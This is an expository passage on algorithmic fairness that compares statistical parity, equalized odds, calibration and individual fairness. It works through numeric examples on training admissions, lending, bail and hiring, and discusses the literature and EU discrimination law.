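Moral disagreement and mathematical conflict can also occur separately. If the two groups had equal base rates, a single system could satisfy all the metrics, but Rawlsians and luck egalitarians would still disagree about whether the applicants had a fair start. Khan and her co-authors further assume that base rates are a rough proxy for people's chances in life, which makes any difference in base rates look like evidence of injustice. But a gap in the records can also come from how someone chose or measured the label.

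## Do the groups really differ, and is the difference unjust?

In the training programme, 50% of applicants from group A would complete the course, compared with 20% from group B. Perhaps instructors mark trainees from B more harshly, although just as many of them master the material. Perhaps B's schools are poor and fewer of its applicants can keep up. Or perhaps people in B have good jobs to go back to and many of them apply on a whim. The confusion matrix would look the same in every case. Equal admission rates would correct an error if the marking is at fault, but they would give places to people who will drop out if the cause is that people in B have better options.

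### Two worldviews

In 2016, the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian described two assumptions that people make about such gaps. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) explain the framework using a company that hires salespeople. The company wants to choose people by their ability to sell, but it cannot see that ability, so it relies on CVs and interviews.

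People who hold the first worldview, "what you see is what you get", believe that the CVs are about equally good evidence for every group, so a gap between groups on paper is a real gap in ability. People who hold the second, which Friedler and her co-authors call structural bias, believe that measurement creates or widens the gap. They often add an axiom, "we're all equal", that the groups have essentially the same abilities whatever the differences in their CVs.

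The first worldview supports individual fairness, because it holds that people with similar records really are similar. It also supports equalized odds, which compares people by their recorded outcomes. It rules out statistical parity, which would treat equally able people differently. On the second worldview, individual fairness would carry the distortion in the records into the decisions, and statistical parity would remove it, but only if the axiom also holds. If the groups differ a little and the CVs exaggerate the difference, equal hiring rates overcorrect.

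Hertweck and her co-authors object that these conclusions follow merely from definitions. The 2016 framework gives moral names to two mathematical properties. It uses "fairness" to mean that people with similar abilities receive similar decisions, and "non-discrimination" to mean that the process does not widen the difference between groups. Someone who thinks the groups' abilities differ because of an injustice has no reason yet to accept that parity would be unfair.

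### From potential to decision

To account for this, Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, innate potential, which they take from Rawls's account of native endowments. A person's potential develops into actual characteristics, someone measures these, and the measurements lead to a decision. Differences between groups can arise at any of these steps.

Suppose that "completing" the training course means getting a pass from an instructor, and that the true numbers per 100 applicants are as follows:

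| Stage | In the training programme | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate potential | Could master the course after an equally good upbringing | 50 | 50 |
| Developed characteristics | Could master it now | 50 | 35 |
| Measurements | Would get a pass from the instructor | 50 | 20 |
| Decisions | Gets a place | 50 | 20 |

Poor schooling has left group B with 15 fewer capable applicants, which creates a gap between potential and developed characteristics. Hertweck and her co-authors call this "life's bias", a term that leaves open whether the effect is unjust. Instructors would fail another 15 people from B who had mastered the course. This gap between characteristics and measurements is measurement bias. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) uses the term technical bias for distortions that the model itself adds. For example, a medical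 model might rely on symptoms that reveal a disease in women but are much less informative in men. The training programme's model adds nothing to the gap in numbers, since it admits 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

Either of the first two distortions could produce the same records. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, in which women appear to repay loans less reliably than men. This would be measurement bias if lenders had quietly allowed men more time, making equally reliable women look worse on paper. It would be life's bias if women were more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder.

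"We're all equal" can mean that the groups have equal potential or that they have equal present ability. In the table, only their potential is equal. Friedler and her co-authors merged the two readings because both led to the same mathematics, but they require different remedies. A director who believes that present abilities are equal should fix the marking, while one who believes only that potential is equal must also decide what to do about the schools.

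### When is statistical parity the right remedy?

Hertweck and colleagues base the moral case for parity on responsibility. Applicants do not control an instructor's prejudice, so it is unfair for them to be disadvantaged by it. They do not control where they grew up either. If lack of control is a reason to keep measurement bias out of decisions, it seems to be a reason to keep out life's bias too.

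This goes too far, because not everything that life does to people is unjust. Some differences in ability come from people's own choices. Some philosophers also think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if this gives the children an advantage and the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. And if a genetic disease is more common in one group, extra medical spending on that group is an unequal circumstance that most people would welcome. The argument therefore arrives at a narrower rule:

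**Decision-makers should enforce statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has driven them apart.**

People who agree on all the facts can still apply this rule differently. A luck egalitarian, for instance, would count the effect of the bedtime stories as unjust.

Hertweck and her co-authors then give counterexamples to the rule in both directions. In their first case, every child has the same innate risk of a painful disorder that shortens life, but pollution raises the risk. Discrimination has kept the "green" group poor, so green mothers more often live beside chemical factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with monthly migraines, and a test identifies exactly which children need it. The test selects more green children, so it violates parity. The rule requires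 parity here because the groups have equal potential and the injustice is severe. But achieving parity would mean withholding treatment from a child who needs it or causing migraines by treating a child who doesn't. The accurate test gives each child what is best for that child, so nobody has grounds to complain about it.

Their second case concerns rescue drones after a flood. A drone is far more likely to save someone in the crowded city, where the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where the green group lives. A system that maximizes the number of lives saved therefore leaves orange residents ten times as likely to survive as green residents. The measurements are accurate, and the groups may live apart because of harmless preferences. But everyone has an equal claim to rescue, and Hertweck and colleagues think this calls for a move towards equal chances. They admit that this case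 is weaker than the first and would balance parity against the number of lives saved.

The rule also corrects too much when biased measurement explains only part of a gap. Suppose that the 15 people in B who fell behind before applying did so through their own free choices, and that the instructors are also biased. Because the groups started with equal potential and there is measurement bias, the rule requires equal admission rates. Yet unbiased marking would still find 50 capable applicants in A and 35 in B, and on this assumption nobody has a reason to object to that difference.

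Weerts and colleagues argue that the problem in the disorder case arises because the rule does not account for how a decision affects people. If every candidate is qualified and would benefit from an interview, an injustice in their upbringing can support equal interview rates, but it cannot support equal rates of a treatment that harms healthy people. Like Khan and her co-authors, they also worry that selection comes too late to make up for poor schooling.

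### What a biased label does to the other metrics

A director who rejects demographic parity might turn to equalized odds or predictive parity. Both depend on the label, which may itself be biased. The label is often a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as an appraisal score used in place of good work or an arrest used in place of a crime.

In the training programme's records, 80% of would-be completers in each group get a place. But 15 capable people in group B are recorded as unable to do the course because instructors would wrongly fail them. Of all the capable applicants in group A, 40 out of 50 get in, which is still 80%. Group B has 35 capable applicants and only 20 places, so at most 57% of them get in. If the four people admitted from B whom instructors would fail really cannot do the work, the figure is 46%.

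Predictive parity has the same weakness. According to the records, 80% of admitted applicants in each group would complete the course. But the true share of B's admitted applicants who can master it could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so the programme may be demanding more of B than of A.

Predicting the label more accurately does not help. A model that predicted the instructors' marks perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would turn away 15 capable people from B and none from A. Weerts and colleagues therefore rule out metrics of predictive performance when the label is biased. The director then has to make an assumption about the true base rates. Assuming that they are equal leads to statistical parity, but the true base rates in the table above differ.

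### Estimating the decision people deserved

Sometimes a researcher can estimate how far the records are off. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, distinguish the recorded decision from the "desert decision", which is the one that a person's actions, efforts or abilities merited. Nobody observes the second, but they prove that it is possible to work out how often people deserved a favourable decision if three assumptions hold:

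- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision does not depend on group.
- Mistakes run in one direction. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision without deserving it, and nobody in the advantaged group deserves one and fails to get it.
- Some further variable helps predict who deserves a favourable decision but does not affect how often deciders discriminate or show favouritism.

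To see how this works, suppose that the further variable is the quality of a résumé, that the applicants are otherwise alike, and that employers invite these shares of them to an interview:

| | Basic résumé | Strong résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (advantaged) | 28% | 55% |
| Group B (disadvantaged) | 12% | 30% |

In group B, the only mistake is to reject people who deserve an interview, and employers do so equally often at both levels of quality. That share cancels when we divide 30% by 12%, so people with strong résumés must deserve an interview 2.5 times as often as people with basic ones. In group A, the only mistake is to invite people who do not deserve it. The same reasoning applied to A's rejections, 45% and 72%, shows that undeserving applicants are 0.625 times as common among strong résumés as among basic ones. Let t be the share of people with basic résumés who deserve an interview.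 Then

1 − 2.5t = 0.625 × (1 − t)

and t = 0.2. So 20% of applicants with basic résumés and 50% of those with strong ones deserve an interview, in both groups. Employers rejected 40% of the deserving applicants in B and invited 10% of the undeserving ones in A.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés, each randomly given a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Zhang's team estimates that about 1.6% of all decisions differed from the one the applicant deserved, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85% to 2.36%. Most of these were rejections of deserving applicants with Black-sounding names. In one cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, nearly all for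 sales jobs, the estimated chance that employers would reject a deserving applicant with a Black-sounding name was around 60%.

They also trained an ordinary model to predict the callbacks. This model rejected 65% of the résumés with Black-sounding names that their own method selected. A model without access to the applicant's race still rejected 34% of them.

An analyst can check some consequences of the assumptions. For instance, group A must do at least as well as group B at each level of quality, and quality must matter in both groups. Data that violate these conditions refute the assumptions, but the assumptions can still be false when the data meet them. In simulations where a tenth of the undeserving people in the disadvantaged group got a favourable decision and a tenth of the deserving people in the advantaged group were denied one, 95% confidence intervals for the amount of unfairness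 contained the true value only about 84% of the time.

The résumé experiment also suits the method unusually well, because researchers assigned the names and graded the quality. A company's hiring files seldom contain a variable like that. The method also takes education and experience at face value, so it treats the effects of poor schooling on a résumé as part of what the applicant deserves. In terms of the four stages, it can undo measurement bias but not life's bias. Zhang and colleagues offer an extension that gives the disadvantaged group extra support, but the decision-maker has to specify how much.

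### Calling a factor "legitimate"

The law firm's lottery among certified paralegals followed conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate factor L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l

Suppose that 60 of A's 100 applicants and 20 of B's 100 hold a school certificate in mathematics. The programme admits 80% of applicants with the certificate and 5% of those without, whatever their group. A gets 48 + 2 = 50 places and B gets 16 + 4 = 20. Conditional statistical parity holds, although A's applicants are two and a half times as likely to get in.

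Whether this clears the programme depends on the certificate. If the course needs the mathematics and anyone can take the exam, the comparison shows that the programme treats equally prepared people alike. If most schools in B's neighbourhoods do not offer the exam, the injustice lies in who can get the certificate, and the director's metric misses it because it conditions on the certificate. Calling a factor legitimate therefore involves both a factual claim that it matters for the task and a moral judgement that it is acceptable for people to gain or lose by it.

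*Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) gives a person's number of previous crimes as a legitimate factor in predicting reoffending. Courts only have records of arrests and convictions, which depend on whom the police stop as well as on who commits crimes, so this factor can itself have measurement bias.

Leaving out a factor can mislead too. A university may admit women at a lower rate than men overall only because women apply more often to its most competitive departments. The fair comparison would be within each department, unless the university has made the departments that women prefer harder to enter.

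### Preserving or transforming bias

When the pandemic stopped England's school-leaving exams in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to estimate pupils' grades. It adjusted them to fit each school's past results, so a brilliant pupil at a school with a weak record could get lower grades than she would have earned. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that the algorithm worked as its designers intended and reproduced the past, including unequal access to good teaching.

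"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" sorts fairness metrics by whether a model that predicts every label correctly would always satisfy them. Metrics that pass this test are "bias preserving", because they are compatible with repeating whatever bias the labels contain. They include equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. The rest are "bias transforming", including statistical parity, conditional statistical parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. The paper classifies 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, two of them only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected trait.

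Wachter and colleagues base their preference for the second class on European Union law. The EU bans direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It also bans indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. One example is a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excludes far more women than men. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as applying the same rule to everyone.

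They argue that if a field such as employment has a history of inequality, a model that accurately reproduces past decisions will reproduce the inequality. In their view, a claimant can therefore use the history to establish a presumption of discrimination, and the company then has to justify its system. The company will struggle to show that the system is necessary if a bias-transforming metric would serve the same aim with less harm. They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people in jurisdictions that seek substantive equality, unless someone has shown that the field has no unjust history or a court has accepted the existing disparity. They would use both kinds of metric to diagnose a system.

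In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) doubt that any metric or threshold can replace the legal test. The EU's Court of Justice rarely relies on statistics and has set no consistent threshold. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for compensation after dismissal, and the court did not think the gap looked considerable. In another, a pension cut fell mainly on older men. An advocate general, who advises the court, reasoned that this reflected men's existing advantage in pay, so the cut needed less justification. The same disparity can be more or less serious in law depending on its cause.

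Enforcing parity carries legal risks. According to Weerts and colleagues, the court has rejected strict quotas and allowed only flexible ones, so using separate thresholds for each group could be unlawful. The court has also ruled against restoring equality by taking a benefit away from the better-off group. The recommendation is also specific to Europe, since *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) observes that American discrimination law does not seem to share the goal of substantive equality.

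*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) defends metrics that depend on true labels. It argues that accuracy is at least necessary for fairness, and perhaps sufficient when a prediction concerns a matter of fact. Forcing equal selection rates ignores real differences in base rates and can harm the people it selects by mistake. Wachter and colleagues accept much of this, and warn that requiring equal approval rates for loans could give loans to people who cannot repay them and drive more of a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy. The defence is convincing when the label is a reliably diagnosed disease, but weak when it is something like "hired" or "rated highly by a manager", which records somebody's judgement.

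The names of the two classes also overstate the difference between them. Wachter and her co-authors point out that equalized odds is conditional statistical parity with the label as the legitimate factor. If the certificate in the training programme is as unjust as the instructors' marks, conditioning on it preserves just as much bias. The advantage of a bias-transforming metric is that somebody has to name the factor. Wachter and colleagues want decision-makers to publish that choice with the resulting figures, so that regulators and the people affected can challenge it.

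### What the director can find out

Technical bias is the easiest distortion to investigate, because the director can compare the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes for each group. Investigating measurement bias requires evidence from outside the records. For instance, examiners who do not know the trainees' groups could re-mark a sample of the trainees' work. If B's marks rise by more than A's, the original labels are suspect. Collecting more marks from the same instructors would only reproduce any bias in the original marks.

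Evidence about life's bias is harder to get. Surveys can show that B's schools have fewer teachers, and researchers can estimate how much this affects learning. But nobody can measure innate potential separately from upbringing, because anyone old enough to take a test has already been shaped by their upbringing. In practice, equal potential is an assumption, which people may adopt because they find it likely or because they think it wrong to assume otherwise about their fellow citizens.

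If the re-marking shows that the instructors were fair, the director still has to decide whether an applicant should lose a place because of poor schooling. With more data, she could find out how many people that decision would affect and how well they would do on the course, but not whether they are entitled to a place.

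## Which errors must fall equally on every group?

Even if the instructors' marks are accurate, the training programme's model rejects some people who would have finished and admits some who drop out. Whether these errors must fall equally on the two groups depends on how they affect people. An applicant rejected from a programme she would have finished has an obvious complaint, while one who is admitted and drops out may or may not be worse off.

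### What a decision is worth to the person

Weerts and colleagues build this point into the account of how groups come to differ. After potential, characteristics, measurements and decisions, they add a fifth stage, the "utility space", which is the net benefit or harm of a decision to the person who receives it. They compare three cases:

| Case | Positive label | Effect of being rightly selected | Effect of being wrongly selected |
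|---|---|---|---|
| Interview selection | Would perform very well in the job | Benefit | Also a benefit, since every candidate is qualified |
| Loans | Would repay | Benefit | Harm, from a debt the person cannot repay |
| Preventive treatment | Would get a deadly disease | Benefit | Harm, from severe side effects |

Equal selection rates distribute the benefit equally only in the interview case. In the other two, how much a person benefits from the decision depends on their label. People who would fall ill have a claim to treatment, and people who would stay healthy have a claim to be spared it. A hospital that accepts both claims has to compare both error rates across groups, which leads to equalized odds.

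Weerts and colleagues point out that equalized odds can still differ from equal benefit. Suppose that missing a case does as much harm as treating a healthy person, and that the model is wrong about 10 of every 100 people in each group. If all the mistakes in group A are needless treatments and all those in group B are missed cases, the groups suffer equal harm on average, but the model is far from satisfying equalized odds. This seems a better reason to distrust the averages than equalized odds, because a sick person in B whom the hospital overlooked had a claim to treatment, and needless treatments in A do nothing to meet it.

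The same mistake can also harm one group more than another. A refused loan does more damage to someone whom other lenders turn away out of prejudice, and an interview is worth more to someone without a job. Weerts and colleagues conclude that when harms differ in this way, no standard metric matches equal benefit in general. The decision-maker has to state how much each kind of error harms the members of each group.

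### A rule of thumb and its exceptions

Practitioners often shorten this analysis to a rule of thumb. They compare how often members of each group miss help they should have had if the decision helps people (true positive rate parity), and how often they are punished when they should not be if it punishes people (false positive rate parity). Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, likewise include the consequences of misclassification among the features of a setting that should guide the choice of metric.

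The rule explains why the same gap in error rates can be alarming in one setting and harmless in another. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* discusses an example by the philosopher Clinton Castro in which a court gives vouchers for anger management counselling to defendants who score high for risk of violence. Far more men than women are violent while on bail, so peaceful men get vouchers at a higher rate than peaceful women. That gap would be serious if a high score led to jail, but here it means only that some men receive counselling they did not need.

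But help can harm the person who gets it. Take a bank with 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 80 would repay, and the bank lends to 72 of them and to 4 of the 20 who would default. In group B, 50 would repay, and the bank lends to 45 of them and to 25 of the 50 who would default. The true positive rate is 90% in both groups, so a bank that follows the rule of thumb will find nothing wrong. Yet 36% of B's borrowers end up in default, compared with 5% of A's. Checking predictive parity would reveal this gap because it compares default rates among borrowers, who are the people harmed.

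Calibration matters most when people use their own scores to make decisions. Fleisher imagines a credit score that helps consumers judge whether they can afford a loan. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repaying for white users but a 60% chance for Black users, Black users will borrow based on misleading scores. Equal error rates would not protect them, since each user needs to know what their own score means.

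The rule of thumb also leaves out people whom the model never scores. Releasing a dangerous defendant is a mistake in the defendant's favour, but it may seriously harm someone else. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a criminal risk score should be judged by its total effect on a minority group, including its crime victims. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that a benefit to bystanders cannot make up for unfairness to the people scored. An exam that wrongly failed many well-prepared men would not become fair to men just because unprepared men then faced less competition for jobs. Her reply seems right about fairness between the people scored, but a court still has to weigh the harm to victims when it decides how cautious to be.

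### One threshold, unequal error rates

The costs of errors determine how sure a decider should be before acting. Hellman describes a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house. The doctor thought it very unlikely that the bat had infected the baby, but untreated rabies kills. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the general formula for someone who wants the best expected result. If w is the value of each cell of the confusion matrix, the decider should act when the probability of the positive label is above

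**[w(TN) − w(FP)] / [w(TN) − w(FP) + w(TP) − w(FN)]**

The threshold is the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting when necessary. If a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 9 units of good, a hospital should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 10%. The threshold is the same for every group if these values are the same.

A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates, however. Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of offending before trial is above 50%, and that its risk estimates are exactly right:

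| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60%, detained | 50 people: 30 would offend, 20 would not | 20 people: 12 would offend, 8 would not |
| Risk of 20%, released | 50 people: 10 would offend, 40 would not | 80 people: 16 would offend, 64 would not |
| True positive rate | 30/40 = 75% | 12/28 = 43% |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |

A harmless defendant in group A is three times as likely to go to jail as one in group B, even though the court treats people with the same risk alike. To lower A's false positive rate to B's 11%, the court could release two thirds of A's high-risk defendants while still detaining everyone in B with the same risk.

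The police could also close the gap without the court changing any of its decisions. Suppose they arrest another 150 people from group A on flimsy grounds, each with a 20% risk, and the court releases them all. Group A now has 180 harmless defendants, of whom 20 are in jail, so its false positive rate falls to 11%. Its true positive rate falls to 30/70, or 43%. Equalized odds now holds exactly, but the same 50 people from A are in jail and another 150 have been arrested pointlessly.

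How a decider treats the marginal person, the one right at the threshold, reveals how strict the decider is. Error rates average over everybody in a group, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on the group's whole distribution of risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, and argue that gaps in error rates between groups reveal more about these distributions than about the quality of the decisions.

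Predictive parity has the same weakness. Economists have long tested lenders for bias by checking whether minority borrowers repay more often than white ones, which would suggest that the lender holds minority borrowers to a higher standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that repayment rates can differ without discrimination if the groups have different risk distributions. They devised a test that estimates decision thresholds and risk distributions together, applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and found that comparing outcome rates alone can mislead in practice.

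The statistical objection is sound, but it doesn't establish that a single threshold is fair. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and wants researchers to study how decisions affect people's welfare. A bank that sets one threshold to maximize profit ignores the harm a refusal does to the applicant. Long's version includes harm to the people judged and allows different thresholds where that harm differs. He thinks, for example, that pretrial detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining them.

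### Coins in two rooms

Some philosophers go further and deny that fairness requires equal error rates at all. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that everybody receives a coin at random and then goes at random into one of two rooms. Each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, gives it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

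| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden considers eleven group criteria, and this algorithm violates every one except calibration. The violations arise because room A has more clear cases. The impossibility theorems do not explain them, since the base rates are equal. No algorithm could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Hedden infers that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for a fair prediction. He leaves open whether a violation can be evidence of unfairness and whether a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision.

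In a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system but think they might be for the most common ones. According to Fleisher, they argue that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas real systems judge one person by data about others. Fleisher answers with a version of the example in which the coins come from factory runs and the labels record how earlier coins from the same run behaved. The algorithm now generalizes from other cases, and it still seems fair.

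Fleisher's answer works because nobody could know more about the coins, but in real systems somebody could often know more about the cases being judged. Ruf and Detyniecki's insurance fraud detector cleared men's honest claims more often than women's, although fraud was equally common in both groups. The same error rates could arise because women's claims are harder to judge, like the coins in room B, or because the insurer collected information that predicts fraud well only for men, which Weerts and colleagues call technical bias. In the second case, they think women could object on grounds of formal equality, since the model serves them worse for reasons unrelated to their claims.

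Calibration has its own counterexamples. Fleisher describes a city that gives every house the top score for lead removal, because the work is cheap and lead poisons children. Black families' homes more often contain lead, so the same score means different risks for different groups, yet nobody has grounds for complaint. A defender of calibration could reply that this score is a decision to treat every house, and that calibration applies only to estimates of risk. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

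Calibration is also too easy to satisfy. Fleisher cites Benjamin Eva's example of a bank that scores borrowers by postcode alone. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default equally often, so the score is calibrated. But the bank uses postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants, most of whom live in poorer areas, and it ignores all information that would identify reliable borrowers there. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Adopting it would remove the conflict between the two families of metrics, but only for people willing to give up full calibration.

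### Does a higher false positive rate put anyone at greater risk?

Long argues against false positive rate parity. He imagines a lecturer who marks papers from two sections of a course, where every paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section a fifth of the Bs are mistakes. So 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2. Filbert, one of those four, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

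Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the lecturer would have marked his paper the same way there. If a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has a complaint of unfairness between groups, and without a complaint there is no unfairness. The section with the lower false positive rate can even be the worse one for Filbert. If the lecturer had been slightly harsher in section 1 and given 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly, the false positive rate there would still have been only 15%, but Filbert would have been better off staying in section 2.

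The numbers do not quite fit Long's assumption that the marking is equally reliable in both sections. The Bs are equally reliable, but the totals imply that 18 of the 20 As in section 1 are correct and only 6 of the 10 in section 2. Long's argument also works in the bail example, where the scores are accurate throughout. The court would still have detained the harmless defendant from group A if he had come from group B with the same risk.

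Long also objects that equal false positive rates can require treating people with the same risk differently. COMPAS, the risk score behind the 2016 dispute, produced a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. If a city used it to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, parity would mean refusing the money to some Black defendants while giving it to white defendants with the same risk. This is a good objection to requiring parity everywhere, but it doesn't apply to requiring parity only for burdens, because on that view a needless payment wrongs nobody.

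Parity may appeal to people because they picture a case where the decision-maker already knows who qualifies. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but must leave 30 of them behind. A fair lottery would give each person the same 20% chance of exclusion, and Long accepts that equal rates are fair here. A court, however, doesn't know which defendants are harmless, so it can equalize their chances only by treating people with the same estimated risk differently.

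Weerts and colleagues suggest that when injustice has raised a group's base rate, its members may reasonably object to a classifier that reproduces the unfair situation. A lender might then adopt a more lenient threshold for them. Long would want the lender to show that errors harm this group more. But he grants that each needless detention may do more harm in a community that already has many harmless people in jail. The false positive rate would then affect how much harm an error does, and therefore which threshold is right. The two positions are closer in practice than the title of Long's paper suggests, although Long would still refuse to equalize rates as an end in itself.

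### Error rates as evidence

Hellman gives a more limited defense of comparing error rates. She argues that predictive parity and calibration concern what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

That separates belief from action too sharply. Once we have settled how bad each kind of error is, the probability determines what to do. Long describes a court that detains everyone with a score of 8, unaware that the score means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. The court is in effect using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants, so miscalibration leads directly to unequal treatment.

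Hellman's own measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and a court that applied his ratio only to white defendants would discriminate. In the bail example the ratio is 1.33 for group A and 0.19 for group B, so the court seems to care much less about jailing harmless people from A than from B.

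She concedes that this appearance can be misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the right balance between releases and convictions would be very different than if they arrested 100 people they had good reason to suspect. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, especially when the group with more false positives has suffered discrimination. The data may be biased, as arrest records can be, or the decision may compound an earlier injustice even though the data are accurate. Her example is a parole board that keeps a prisoner who was abused as a child locked up because victims of child abuse reoffend more often. Even if the prediction is correct, the prisoner suffers a second time because of what somebody else did.

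A sceptic could reply that the difference in base rates is already a reason to look for both problems. Hellman answers that the error rates show how the difference affects people, and therefore how much effort should go into getting better data. Fleisher extends the idea to all the group criteria, treating each as evidence, which further facts can outweigh or cancel. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt even though an innocent person may have left them. The weight of an error-rate gap as evidence depends on what a fair system would have produced in that setting.

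On its own, then, a gap establishes only that people with the same recorded outcome met with different decisions at different rates. To find out whether somebody has wronged them, an auditor has to separate several possible causes:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| A stricter threshold for one group | Whether borderline cases have the same risk in both groups |
| Miscalibrated scores | How often the outcome occurs at each score |
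| Poorer information about one group | Whether other data would distinguish its members better |
| A biased label | Evidence from outside the records |
| Different distributions of risk | Whether the gap remains expected with accurate scores and one threshold |

In the training programme, calibrated scores and a single threshold are enough to produce the whole gap in false positive rates. If dropping out is harmful, group A suffered more of that harm, even though everyone admitted from either group had the same 20% risk of dropping out.

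## When should individuals be compared instead of groups?

Group metrics compare averages, which can look fair even when individuals have good reason to complain. Suppose the training programme gives each group 35 places, choosing the strongest applicants from group A but choosing at random from group B. Selection rates are equal, but the best-prepared people in B may lose their places to people who will struggle with the course. Individual fairness instead compares an applicant with similar applicants, and counterfactual fairness compares her with the person she would have been in the other group.

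### Similar people, similar chances

Aristotle held that like cases deserve like treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this maxim into a condition that a computer can check. For any two people x and y, let d(x, y) be the distance between them in the respects that matter for the decision, from 0 for people who are exactly alike to 1 for people who are completely different. Let p(x) and p(y) be their chances of selection. A yes-or-no decision is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

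**|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)**

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example of two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, so the distance between them is 0.01. One comes from a richer family, which the college considers irrelevant. But the college's model, trained on past admissions, gives the applicants chances of 0.9 and 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is twenty times as large as the condition allows.

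The condition also rules out sharp cut-offs. Suppose the director of the training programme measures the distance between two applicants by dividing the difference in their test scores by 50. If she admits everyone with at least 65 points, an applicant with 64 has no chance of a place and an applicant with 65 is certain of one, although they are only 0.02 apart. To comply, she could run a weighted lottery in which the chance of a place rises steadily from 0 at 40 points to 1 at 90, giving these two applicants chances of 48% and 50%. Fleisher cites a similar worry about law, that strictly treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

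A rule that gives everybody the same chance always satisfies the condition. Dwork and her co-authors therefore let the decider assign a loss to each possible decision, and have a computer find the rule with the lowest expected loss that still satisfies the condition for every pair of people.

Individual fairness was developed because statistical parity is easy to abuse. An employer can interview minority candidates at the required rate but deliberately choose weak ones, then cite their poor results as a reason not to hire from that group. An employer can also do harm through ignorance. If the most talented people in one group go into science and the most talented in another go into finance, a firm that recruits equally from both groups' finance graduates will miss the first group's strongest candidates. Individual fairness prevents the first employer's abuse because it requires similarly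 strong minority and majority candidates to have nearly the same chance of an interview.

### What the similarity measure decides

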